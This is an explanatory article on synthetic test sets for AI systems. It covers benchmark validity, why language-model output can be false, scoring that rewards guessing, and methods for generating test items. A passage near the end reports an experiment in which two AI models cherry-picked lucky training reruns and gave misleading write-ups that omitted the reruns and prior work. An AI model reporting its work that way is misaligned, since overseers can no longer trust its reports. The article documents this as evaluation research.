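# Synthetic data for testing AI systems, and why synthetic outputs cannot be taken as fact

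## What is a synthetic test set, and why would anyone build one?

A synthetic test set is a collection of questions, tasks or scenarios that a program or an AI model has made up and that developers use to test an AI system. It replaces or supplements material from real people and events, such as customers' questions, exam papers and logs of past conversations. The practice is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests for comparing models) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 31.2% used items from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

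Synthetic data is older than today's language models. Programmers have long filled unfinished software with dummy records, and researchers have simulated scarce data since at least the 1970s, as Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) recount in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. Off-the-shelf language models have since removed most of the specialist work, so anyone who can write a prompt can now generate a few thousand test questions.

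### The parts of a test

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers customers' questions from its help documents, one of which gives the refund period as 30 days. A test item is one question, task or scenario given to the system being tested, such as "How long do I have to ask for my money back?" The reference answer, or label, is the answer that counts as correct, here 30 days. If a model wrote the question from the refund document, that model is the generator. The assistant is the target model. If it replies "60 days", a judge, which is another model, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it wrong. If the assistant gets 170 of 200 items right, its score is 85%.

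Some tests can be scored without a judge. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching to check at least some answers, and 17.1% used a model as judge. But exact matching is poorly suited to help-desk answers, because they run to several steps and two good answers can have few words in common.

Wix, a website-building company, has published a test of this kind, *WixQA*. Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025) built assistants that searched the company's 6,221 help articles and gave the five best matches to a language model, which wrote the answer. They tried four language models on three sets of questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer contained the essential facts of the reference answer.

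| | Expert-written set | "Simulated" set | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 | 200 | 6,221 |
| Questions | Real customer queries | A model's summary of real support chats | GPT-4o, one per article |
| Reference answers | Support experts | A model's summary, which experts then checked | GPT-4o |
| Items that need several articles | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| Factuality scores of the four models (0 to 1) | 0.76–0.85 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.83–0.87 |

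The scores in the table come from the better of the two search methods that Cohen and colleagues tried. The middle column shows that a test set can be partly real and partly synthetic. Customers had those problems, a model put them into words, and people then followed the instructions in each answer to see whether they worked.

### Inputs, answers and settings

A test's input, its reference answer and the setting around them can each be synthetic. They go wrong in different ways, and checking one gives little evidence about the others.

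Synthetic inputs can be unlike the questions people ask. In the Wix case, GPT-4o wrote each question from a single article, so no question needs two. A real customer wrote that they could no longer open their old email account, needed to change their password and had a recovery phone number on file. The expert's answer combines an article on recovering an account with another on changing its address. An assistant that could never combine articles would lose no points on the synthetic set but would fail many of the real queries. Synthetic inputs can also be repetitive. One practitioner whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed wanted prompts about many social and cultural identities for a safety test, but found that "all the responses were about tacos" because the pipeline had been adding the same example about Mexican food to every request.

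The danger with a synthetic reference answer is that it may be wrong. If it is, a target model that answers correctly loses the point, and one that repeats the generator's mistake gains it. Language models do produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, though a generator is less likely to do so when it is given the source article. Two experts read a random 250 of GPT-4o's question-and-answer pairs for Wix and judged over 90% of the answers correct and relevant to the article. That's a good rate, but a set of 6,221 could still contain some 600 faulty answers.

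The setting is whatever surrounds the question, including the customer who replies, the account records the assistant can look up, the tools it can call, and the files it can open. Synthetic settings usually go wrong because events unfold as they never would in real use. In another attempted safety test from the interviews, a model played the user. When the target model declined to produce stereotypes, the simulated user, which had also been safety-trained, replied "Great, you should not," so the conversation put none of the intended pressure on the target. Similarly, if the help-document assistant were tested with a mock billing tool that always responds at once, the test would not show what the assistant does when the real tool times out.

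### Reasons for building one

People often build a synthetic test set because there is no real data yet. Before an assistant launches, no customer has asked it anything, so the company can either wait for complaints or make up questions. Kapania and colleagues, who spoke to 19 AI practitioners and 10 experts on responsible AI in mid-2024, heard this reason for new kinds of task with no established dataset. The lack of real questions also makes the made-up ones hard to check, because nobody can tell how much they differ from what customers would ask.

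After launch, real users' questions are available, but they contain names, addresses and account details. One practitioner explained that real customers' feedback had to be deleted after 30 days and fell under the GDPR, the European data protection law, whereas a synthetic version "does not have those same encumbrances". Interviewees admitted that the law here was a grey area. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites privacy, regulation and the time that manual work takes as reasons for building a system that generates tailored test sets.

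Synthetic tests can cover cases that rarely appear in logs or that nobody wants to wait for. The help-desk company wants to know how its assistant responds when a caller tries to persuade it to reveal another customer's address. Ten thousand ordinary chats may not contain one such attempt, but a generator can write five hundred in an afternoon. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes building test suites around specific failure modes as a growing alternative to fixed, human-written benchmarks. Generating the data also lets developers control the mix of cases. A practitioner building a test for hate-speech detection found that the public datasets over-represented some identity groups and often held far more toxic text than harmless text.

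Tests also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, because it can no longer distinguish between them. It is contaminated when its items, or close variants of them, end up in a model's training data. Newly generated items could help with both problems. Keeping test data secret is another way to avoid contamination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to test models on data they cannot have seen, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

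People also build synthetic test sets to save time and labour, which probably decides more cases than the other reasons. A practitioner who worked on automated attacks told Kapania and colleagues that a human security expert could spend up to 45 minutes with a system to produce a single sample. In another interviewee's organisation, dozens of teams evaluated models every week. In the announcement of its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

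This saving can lower the quality of the test. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of tests in Icelandic, notes that test makers increasingly work in languages they do not speak, using machine translation or generated questions. Its error analysis found clear differences between those tests and tests written or translated by people, especially where nobody had checked the output.

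### What a test can support

Whether a flawed set is good enough depends on what its owner wants to claim. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines validity as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. A single item is valid if it meets its specification and has a correct reference answer. For a whole test, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows a long tradition in educational measurement and attaches validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, so nobody can say whether a test set is valid without saying what it is for. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

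The help-desk company might want to make any of three claims, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before: that its assistant sometimes gets the refund period wrong, that a new version is better than the old one, or that customers get a correct answer 85% of the time.

**One case is enough to show that a failure exists.** If the assistant answers "60 days" and a person confirms that the document gives 30, the fault is real, regardless of who or what wrote the question or how odd the other questions in the set are. The reference answer must be correct, and the test setting must not have caused the error. A run without failures does not show that the assistant has none, because it may only mean that the generator never produced a question that would expose one.

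**System A beats system B.** This claim requires a test that is fair to both systems, and giving them the same items does not ensure that. Cohen and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. On the expert-written questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first of the four models by word overlap with the reference answer and last by factuality, while GPT-4o ranked last by overlap and first by factuality. The experts were told to copy from the help articles as far as possible, so a high overlap score may partly reflect quotation. GPT-4o itself judged factuality, which raises the possibility of self-bias, a model's advantage on a test that it wrote or judges.

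A model's score also depends on which questions are in the set. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

To see whether two tests order the same systems alike, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

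τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Four models make six pairs. Both tests put five of the pairs in the same order and differ only on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. With only four models the measure is coarse, because swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.33.

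The rankings agree less in the Wix results than in the textbook case. Ranked by factuality on the expert-written questions, GPT-4o comes first, followed by Claude 3.7, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the synthetic questions, the order is GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Claude. The two rankings agree on the order of four pairs of models and disagree on two, which gives a tau of 0.33. This disagreement may be concerning, but chance could account for some of it, because only 0.04 separates the top and bottom models on the synthetic set, and the figures come from a single run.

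In older branches of machine learning, model rankings have usually stayed stable across datasets. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, image classifiers kept much the same order from one dataset to another, even on a set of noisy web images that researchers had designed to be as unlike the original as possible. Their accuracy, however, differed between datasets. The essay adds that rankings are less stable on the many-task benchmarks now used for language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

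**The system is right X% of the time in real use.** This is the claim customers and managers care about, and it is the hardest to support with a test. The questions must be a fair sample of what people ask, the reference answers must be right, and the setting must behave like the live product. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 85% has a margin of about five percentage points on 200 items and less than one on 6,221. But these margins apply only to questions of the kind the generator produces, which may differ from what customers ask, so adding items does not make up for a poor sample.

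The assistant with Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.84 on the synthetic Wix questions, 0.76 on the expert-written set and 0.66 on the condensed real chats. These scores are average ratings by a judge, not the share of customers the assistant would help. Even the set from real chats leaves out some of what a live assistant receives, because Cohen and colleagues filtered out requests for a human agent, ambiguous queries and questions that the help articles could not answer.

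According to Reynolds, a benchmark score describes a model's responses to test questions. Claims about a product built on that model, about its output after human review, and about the consequences for clients each need their own evidence. In his example, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

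## Why can a model's output not be taken as fact?

A language model produces probable text, and probable text can be false. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until the probabilities it gives to text match how often such text occurs in an enormous body of writing. This procedure doesn't check whether any sentence is true. A well-fitted model produces many true sentences because its training text contains many. But it also learns what a birthday, a case citation or a refund period looks like, and it can produce a plausible one even if it hasn't learned the correct one.

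In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but his birthday is in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all plausible for a computer scientist but wrong.

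### Resemblance and truth

A set of synthetic records can match the statistics of a real population even though each record is invented. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 8% of them with diabetes, and a program generates 10,000 synthetic records in the same proportions. One record describes a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who takes metformin. Even if the set matches the hospital's patients on every statistic compared, this woman does not exist. The hospital can still use her record to help test whether its booking software handles a realistic mix of ages and illnesses, but it would be a serious mistake to count it as evidence that metformin works.

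Synthetic data also matches real data only in the statistics that the program's builder thought to reproduce. A generator that reproduces the distribution of ages and the distribution of diagnoses, but draws the two separately, will produce some records of six-year-olds with dementia.

Data can match the overall statistics of a population even when almost every entry is wrong. For example, a program could assign everyone in a country a random birthday, with the right number of births in each month. The results would reproduce the country's birth calendar, but only about one person in 365 would have the correct date. Pretraining rewards this kind of resemblance, which is not enough for an answer key, where each entry must be true.

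### The link between generating and classifying

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. They argue that producing one is in a sense harder, because a model that produces only valid statements implicitly classifies every candidate as valid or invalid.

The set-up is a finite collection of plausible strings of text, which divides into valid strings *V* and errors *E*. For the classification task, half the examples come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be entirely valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can act as the classifier. It accepts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Write err_iiv for the share of examples that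 this rule misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid") and err for the probability that the model, when it generates text, produces an error. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

The rule can fail by accepting errors or by rejecting valid strings, and the bound follows from counting both kinds of failure. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the rule accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. If the rejected valid strings make up a tenth of the training text, then about a tenth of the model's output, to within δ, must also fall below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, since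 each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest must be errors. The bound includes a factor of 2 because valid strings and errors each make up half of the examples.

A second version of the theorem applies to models that respond to prompts, and uses the number of valid and wrong answers to each question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the rule misclassifies 20% of the examples, the model must give false birthdays at least 0.40 − 2/364 ≈ 39% of the time, minus δ.

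How much this proves depends on the assumptions:

- The training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains plenty, and Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates from it, because models copy mistakes.
- Wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a true-or-false question the term |*V*|/|*E*| is so large that the bound is empty, and the paper proves a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.
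- δ is small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the strings above the threshold, a simple rescaling would lower the quantity that pretraining minimises, so a well-trained model should have little miscalibration left to remove.

The third assumption holds best for a base model, which has only been through pretraining. Later training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every system must produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample: a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it models language very poorly. A system can avoid errors on facts it had no way to learn, but only by departing from the distribution of text that pretraining trains it to match.

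*Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the argument, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, and notes that the earlier version contains no semantic notion of truth. The 2024 version defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one, while Wikipedia's mistakes count as facts. The 2025 paper separates valid strings from false ones, but it assumes that all the training text is valid. That assumption is reasonable for a lower bound, but it gives little assurance to anyone who wants an answer key, because a model could be free of hallucination in the 2024 sense and still repeat every error in its sources.

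### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, because the classification task is hopeless for them. A model can learn to spell from examples because the rules carry over from one word to another, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. This draws on an idea from Alan Turing that, in a sample from a large population, the fraction of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item drawn will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in a text concern people whose birthday it mentions just once. Then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text never gives, and a model that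 answers questions about those birthdays can only guess.

With *N* training examples, |*E*| wrong answers to each question and a singleton rate sr, the theorem gives, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The third term matters for small collections. At 10,000 examples it is 0.90, which makes the bound useless. At a billion it is 0.005, so a singleton rate of 20% implies false birthdays at least 19% of the time, less δ. A companion result shows a calibrated model can have an error rate close to this bound, so the estimate is nearly exact under its assumptions. These include that each fact can be written in only one way, that answers are independent of one another, and that questions come up as often in use as in training.

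Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it many times. But test authors usually want specialised, obscure questions that existing benchmarks don't include. The training text has the least information on such questions, so reference answers drawn from the model's memory are most likely to be invented.

Models also make errors for reasons other than rarity. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, although the question contains all the information needed. Models of this kind process words in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error: questions unlike anything in the training data, problems that no computer can solve in reasonable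 time (such as decrypting a well-encrypted message), and false statements copied from the training text.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from asserting falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this stage because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points, and the model does better to abstain.

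They propose that each test state a confidence target *t* in its instructions. A wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which makes an answer worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*. The table gives the average score for answering; abstaining always scores 0. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.75 (penalty 3) | Target 0.9 (penalty 9) |
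|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds no answer.

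The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring explains why current models guess. The paper bases that explanation on incentives and its count of benchmarks. It doesn't include an experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules to see whether the penalty changes the model's behaviour.

### How often current models are wrong

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that penalizes wrong answers. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it consists of 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools. It therefore measures recall, and a product with web search might do better.

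The questions are also harder than everyday ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a specialist testing firm, revised its own question set in October, it removed the saturated questions and had to fix others that were ambiguous or wrong.

The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, at 67, with 79% of questions correct, so it answered about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about 13% of the time. A developer who had this model write reference answers to similar questions from memory could expect a similar share of them to be wrong.

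Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Astra therefore gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not 59% of all questions. Only Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than Astra, and its hallucination rate, calculated from its own figures, is a little over half.

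Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of 4%. They know less than Astra by this test, but when they can't give a correct answer, they almost always decline or give a partial one. Such a wide gap between leading models suggests that training can make a model more or less likely to guess, as Kalai and colleagues claim, although we can't tell from the scores what Google did differently. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

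### When models agree

Keeping only the answers that several models agree on can filter out one model's errors, but it helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

If two models each get 80% of birthday questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, they will both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong date on about 0.01%. Only about one in 5,800 of the answers they agree on will then be wrong. If instead both models fail on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong date on half of those, they will agree on 90% of questions, and one in nine of the agreed answers will be wrong. That is an error rate of 11%, compared with 20% for either model alone.

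Real models are less independent than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of them and found that their mistakes overlap substantially. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the overlap arises because many models are modified versions of the same original. The study included at least five variants of Qwen2.5-7B that several groups had modified and published under new names. Agreement among those five would be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent models. Models from separate companies also learn from much of the same public text, including its popular misconceptions.

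The failures that Kalai and colleagues collected suggest when agreement between models is informative. The three models that invented a dissertation title each gave a different one, so comparing their answers would have exposed the problem. On the letter count, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, and models that answer 2 or 3 will often give the same wrong number. Models tend to invent different details because nothing leads them to the same one, but they tend to share errors that have a common cause, such as a widespread myth or the same way of splitting words. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but agreement rules out only some of the ways it could be wrong.

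### Checks outside the generator

A reference answer can be trusted when it has passed a check that doesn't depend on how likely the generator rates that answer. Suppose a generator produces the question "How many days are there from 3 February to 17 May 2024?" and gives 103 as the answer. A short program that counts the days returns 104, because 2024 was a leap year. The program would return 104 regardless of the generator's confidence in 103 or how many other models had given the same answer.

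The right check depends on the kind of statement. An answer about the help-desk company's refund period can be checked against the passage in the help document that gives 30 days. That passage only shows what the document states. If the company changed its policy last week and forgot to update the page, an answer of 30 days is grounded in the document but false. To check a claim about how long a battery lasts, somebody has to run the battery down. People can also review answers, but this costs more and they make mistakes too.

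Some current benchmarks check models' outputs as part of their scoring. Artificial Analysis uses a suite of automated tests to determine whether a model's work on terminal tasks passes. Its legal benchmark compares every document a model drafts with the task's source files, and gives no credit to a draft with a material hallucination, even if the draft meets all the other criteria.

Mathematics has the strictest checks, and a recent case shows why model output needs them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that were written by an internal model and reported progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. The three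 withdrawals reflect only what was found within a day, so 3 in 722 can't serve as an error rate for the collection. The case also shows that one false result can spread to others that build on it. The same can happen in a test set if a generator writes several items from one faulty fact.

Lean catches that kind of slip in a proof. It is a language in which the author writes out a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small, fixed program then checks that each step follows from the ones before. If a sign is wrong and the next step depends on it, the check fails at that line. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. According to a November 2026 post on the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code of this sort. Lean can't check whether the formal theorem expresses the question that people meant to ask.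 Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Running code is a weaker safeguard when the model chooses which runs to report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

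The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Even if a method adds nothing, the best of ten runs will, by chance, score on average about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true score. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. Both models also presented their methods as new and said almost nothing about the existing work behind them.

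Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence might therefore have found little to correct. The Epoch researchers found the problem by reading the record of what the models had done and checking each result, and they excluded gains that came from reruns.

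## How are synthetic test items generated?

The main methods differ in where the reference answer comes from. A program can compute the answer, a document can supply it, an edit to a real item can change that item's answer in a known way, or a developer can choose the answer first and have a model write an item to fit. All methods produce some bad items, so developers usually generate far more items than they need and then filter them.

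### Templates and programs

A template is a sentence with gaps. A program fills the gaps and works out the answer. For the help-document assistant, a template might be "I bought my plan on [date]. What is the last day I can ask for a refund?" If the program picks 20 January and adds the refund period of 30 days, the reference answer is 19 February. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, varies the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems in the same way.

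In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from single questions to a whole fictional world:

1. The program grows family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child. It then makes pairs of people friends at random.
2. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies.
3. Templates turn these facts into a short encyclopedia entry for each person, with lines such as "The job of David is a farmer."
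4. A grammar builds questions by nesting one phrase inside another, so "Who is the friend of David?" can grow into "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?"
5. For every question, the program also writes a query in Prolog, a logic programming language, which finds all the correct answers in the database.

The target model receives only the encyclopedia entries. Suppose the question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the birdwatcher?" Prolog looks up the birdwatcher, David, and then his friend, Maria. The entries mention only close relatives such as siblings and sons, so a rule in the program defines a nephew as a sibling's son. Maria's brother Paul has two sons, Leo and Max, so the reference answer lists both.

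These answers are as reliable as the facts and rules behind them. A faulty rule makes every question that uses it unreliable, but a programmer only has to fix it once. The nephew rule, for instance, leaves out the sons of a spouse's siblings, whom many English speakers would count as nephews.

Templates produce stiff prose. Gong and colleagues tried having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, write the entries instead, but it introduced factual errors, so they went back to templates. With templates, they can make worlds of any size (100,000 people take about six minutes on eight processor cores) and set how many steps each question needs, which makes it easier to see why a system fails. In a world of 5,000 people, GPT-4o scored 10% when it received four entries chosen at the start and 37% when it could search repeatedly. Repeated search helps because nobody can know that Maria's entry is relevant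 before reading David's. Those scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, but the same comparison works on any model.

### Questions written from documents

Most organisations keep their facts in documents, not in a database. *YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source program that turns PDFs, Word files and web pages into test questions.

The program first converts each document to plain text and splits it into chunks. It adds sentences to a chunk until the chunk has reached a minimum length and the next sentence would either change the subject or make the chunk too long. It detects a change of subject by comparing the sentences' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The program also joins randomly chosen chunks to encourage questions that need several passages. None of GPT-4o's questions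 for Wix needed more than one. However, randomly chosen chunks may have little to do with each other, which can lead to contrived questions.

Several language models then write the questions, which gives more variety than using one model. Each model receives one or more chunks and a summary of the whole document, and returns questions, answers and exact quotations that support the answers.

Next comes a citation check. For each quotation, the program finds the most similar stretch of the source text and calculates

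match = 2 × (characters the two share, in order) / (length of quotation + length of stretch)

An exact quotation scores 1. The program averages the scores of an item's quotations and keeps the item only if the average exceeds 0.85. This catches most invented quotations, but an item with five exact quotations and one that scores 0.3 averages 0.88 and passes. Finally, the program groups questions that have nearly the same meaning, keeps one from each group, and gives it a weight equal to the size of the group.

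A quotation can be genuine and not support the answer. One generated question asked how a baby's death at a daycare had influenced testimony on a bill. According to the reference answer, the death had moved the committee and strengthened the opposition. The quotation was real, but it described only how the mother learned that her son had died. Human annotators rejected this item but judged about 85% of the filtered questions valid.

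The choice of generator also affects how valid and varied the questions are. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest share of valid questions, at 96%, but its questions were the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B produced the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid. A generator may score higher on validity because it produces more routine questions.

To test the whole process, the researchers gave the program Wikipedia pages and had it write questions imitating seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. This cost less than $15. Averaged over the seven subjects, eight models ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the originals. That match is somewhat fragile, because Qwen1 72B led Qwen2.5 7B by an average of only 0.2 points on the new questions, compared with 2.7 on the originals.

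The new questions were also harder in some subjects and easier in others. Qwen2.5 72B's score fell from 91% to 52% in social science but rose from 56% to 65% in virology. Because of such shifts, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30 when the researchers pooled all the models and subjects. Within single subjects, the models kept a broadly similar order.

In an illustrative case, the help-desk company applies this method to 120 help articles, which yield 400 chunks and 100 joined groups. Two generators write three questions for each chunk and group. The company adds an answerability check, a giveaway check and quotas to the steps in *YourBench*.

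| Stage | Items left | What the stage removes |
|---|---|---|
| Question writing | 3,000 | Nothing yet |
| Citation check | 2,650 | Items whose quotations are not in the article |
| Answerability check | 2,100 | Questions that the passage does not settle |
| Giveaway check | 1,950 | Questions that contain their own answer |
| Duplicate removal | 1,150 | Reworded copies of other questions |
| Quotas | 500 | Surplus questions on common topics |

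Three of the 3,000 items might look like this:

| Question | Reference answer | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| "I bought a yearly plan three weeks ago. Can I still get my money back?" | Yes, the refund period is 30 days. | Good. The assistant has to find the rule and apply it. |
| "Can I get a refund if I paid with a gift card?" | Yes, within 30 days. | Unanswerable. The article does not mention gift cards, but the item passes the citation check because it quotes a real sentence about the 30 days. |
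| "Does the 30-day refund period still cover me on day 25?" | Yes. | Gives away its answer. The question contains the one fact the assistant should have looked up. |

### Edits to real items

A developer can also take a real item and change something that should change the answer. The company could keep a customer's question about refunds, change "30 days" to "45 days" in the help article, and expect the assistant to answer 45. If it still answers 30, it may be relying on memory or on an old copy of the article. The question is as realistic as before, and the developer knows the new answer.

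But facts are connected, so one edit can create contradictions elsewhere. Gong and colleagues give the example of changing Mozart's year of birth to 2025, which would also require removing his possible meeting with Beethoven in 1787 from Beethoven's article. Similarly, if another help article includes an instruction to ask for refunds "within the first month", the assistant now has support for both answers.

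Larger edits to an existing item require a new answer. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing Python exercises and either rewrites one to be easier, equally hard or harder, or combines ideas from several. For example, a harder version of "find the sum of an array" allows the array to contain other lists. For each new exercise, GPT-4o writes a solution and tests, the system runs them, and GPT-4o uses the results to revise both. The solutions and tests agree more often after each round, but the gains are small after the third.

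Running the code shows that the solution passes the tests, but not that the solution or the tests fit the question, since the same model wrote both and may have misread it. The researchers checked 100 problems from each of six datasets by hand and found 96 to 98 in each sample fully correct. That is a good result, although three errors in a sample of 100 are still compatible with a true error rate of 8%.

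Some questions were also unclear. One combined exercise is to write a function that rotates a list while "ensuring" that no three neighbouring numbers add up to more than a threshold, but it doesn't specify what the function should do when they exceed it. In a final step, the model reads the tests and adds the missing details to the question. This raised most target models' scores by 5 to 15 percentage points, so some of the original difficulty must have come from ambiguity.

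### Items written to a specification

When there is no document or existing item to start from, a developer can describe the item and have a model write it. Asking for 500 varied questions tends to produce many similar ones, so developers often draw each question's attributes at random first. The help-desk company might draw "billing", "angry customer", "two sentences" and "the articles do not contain the answer". The last attribute already determines that the assistant should admit it doesn't know.

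*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) uses this method to test how well models sort library documents. A program independently draws a subject, genre, audience, tone, region and length, along with some topics, and a model writes a document to match. The drawn subject is the reference answer when a target model has to identify the document's subject. Independent draws produce combinations that few libraries hold, such as a technical puzzle set about agricultural conservation and quantum mechanics. In a real collection, certain subjects and genres go together, so a model could guess the subject from the style.

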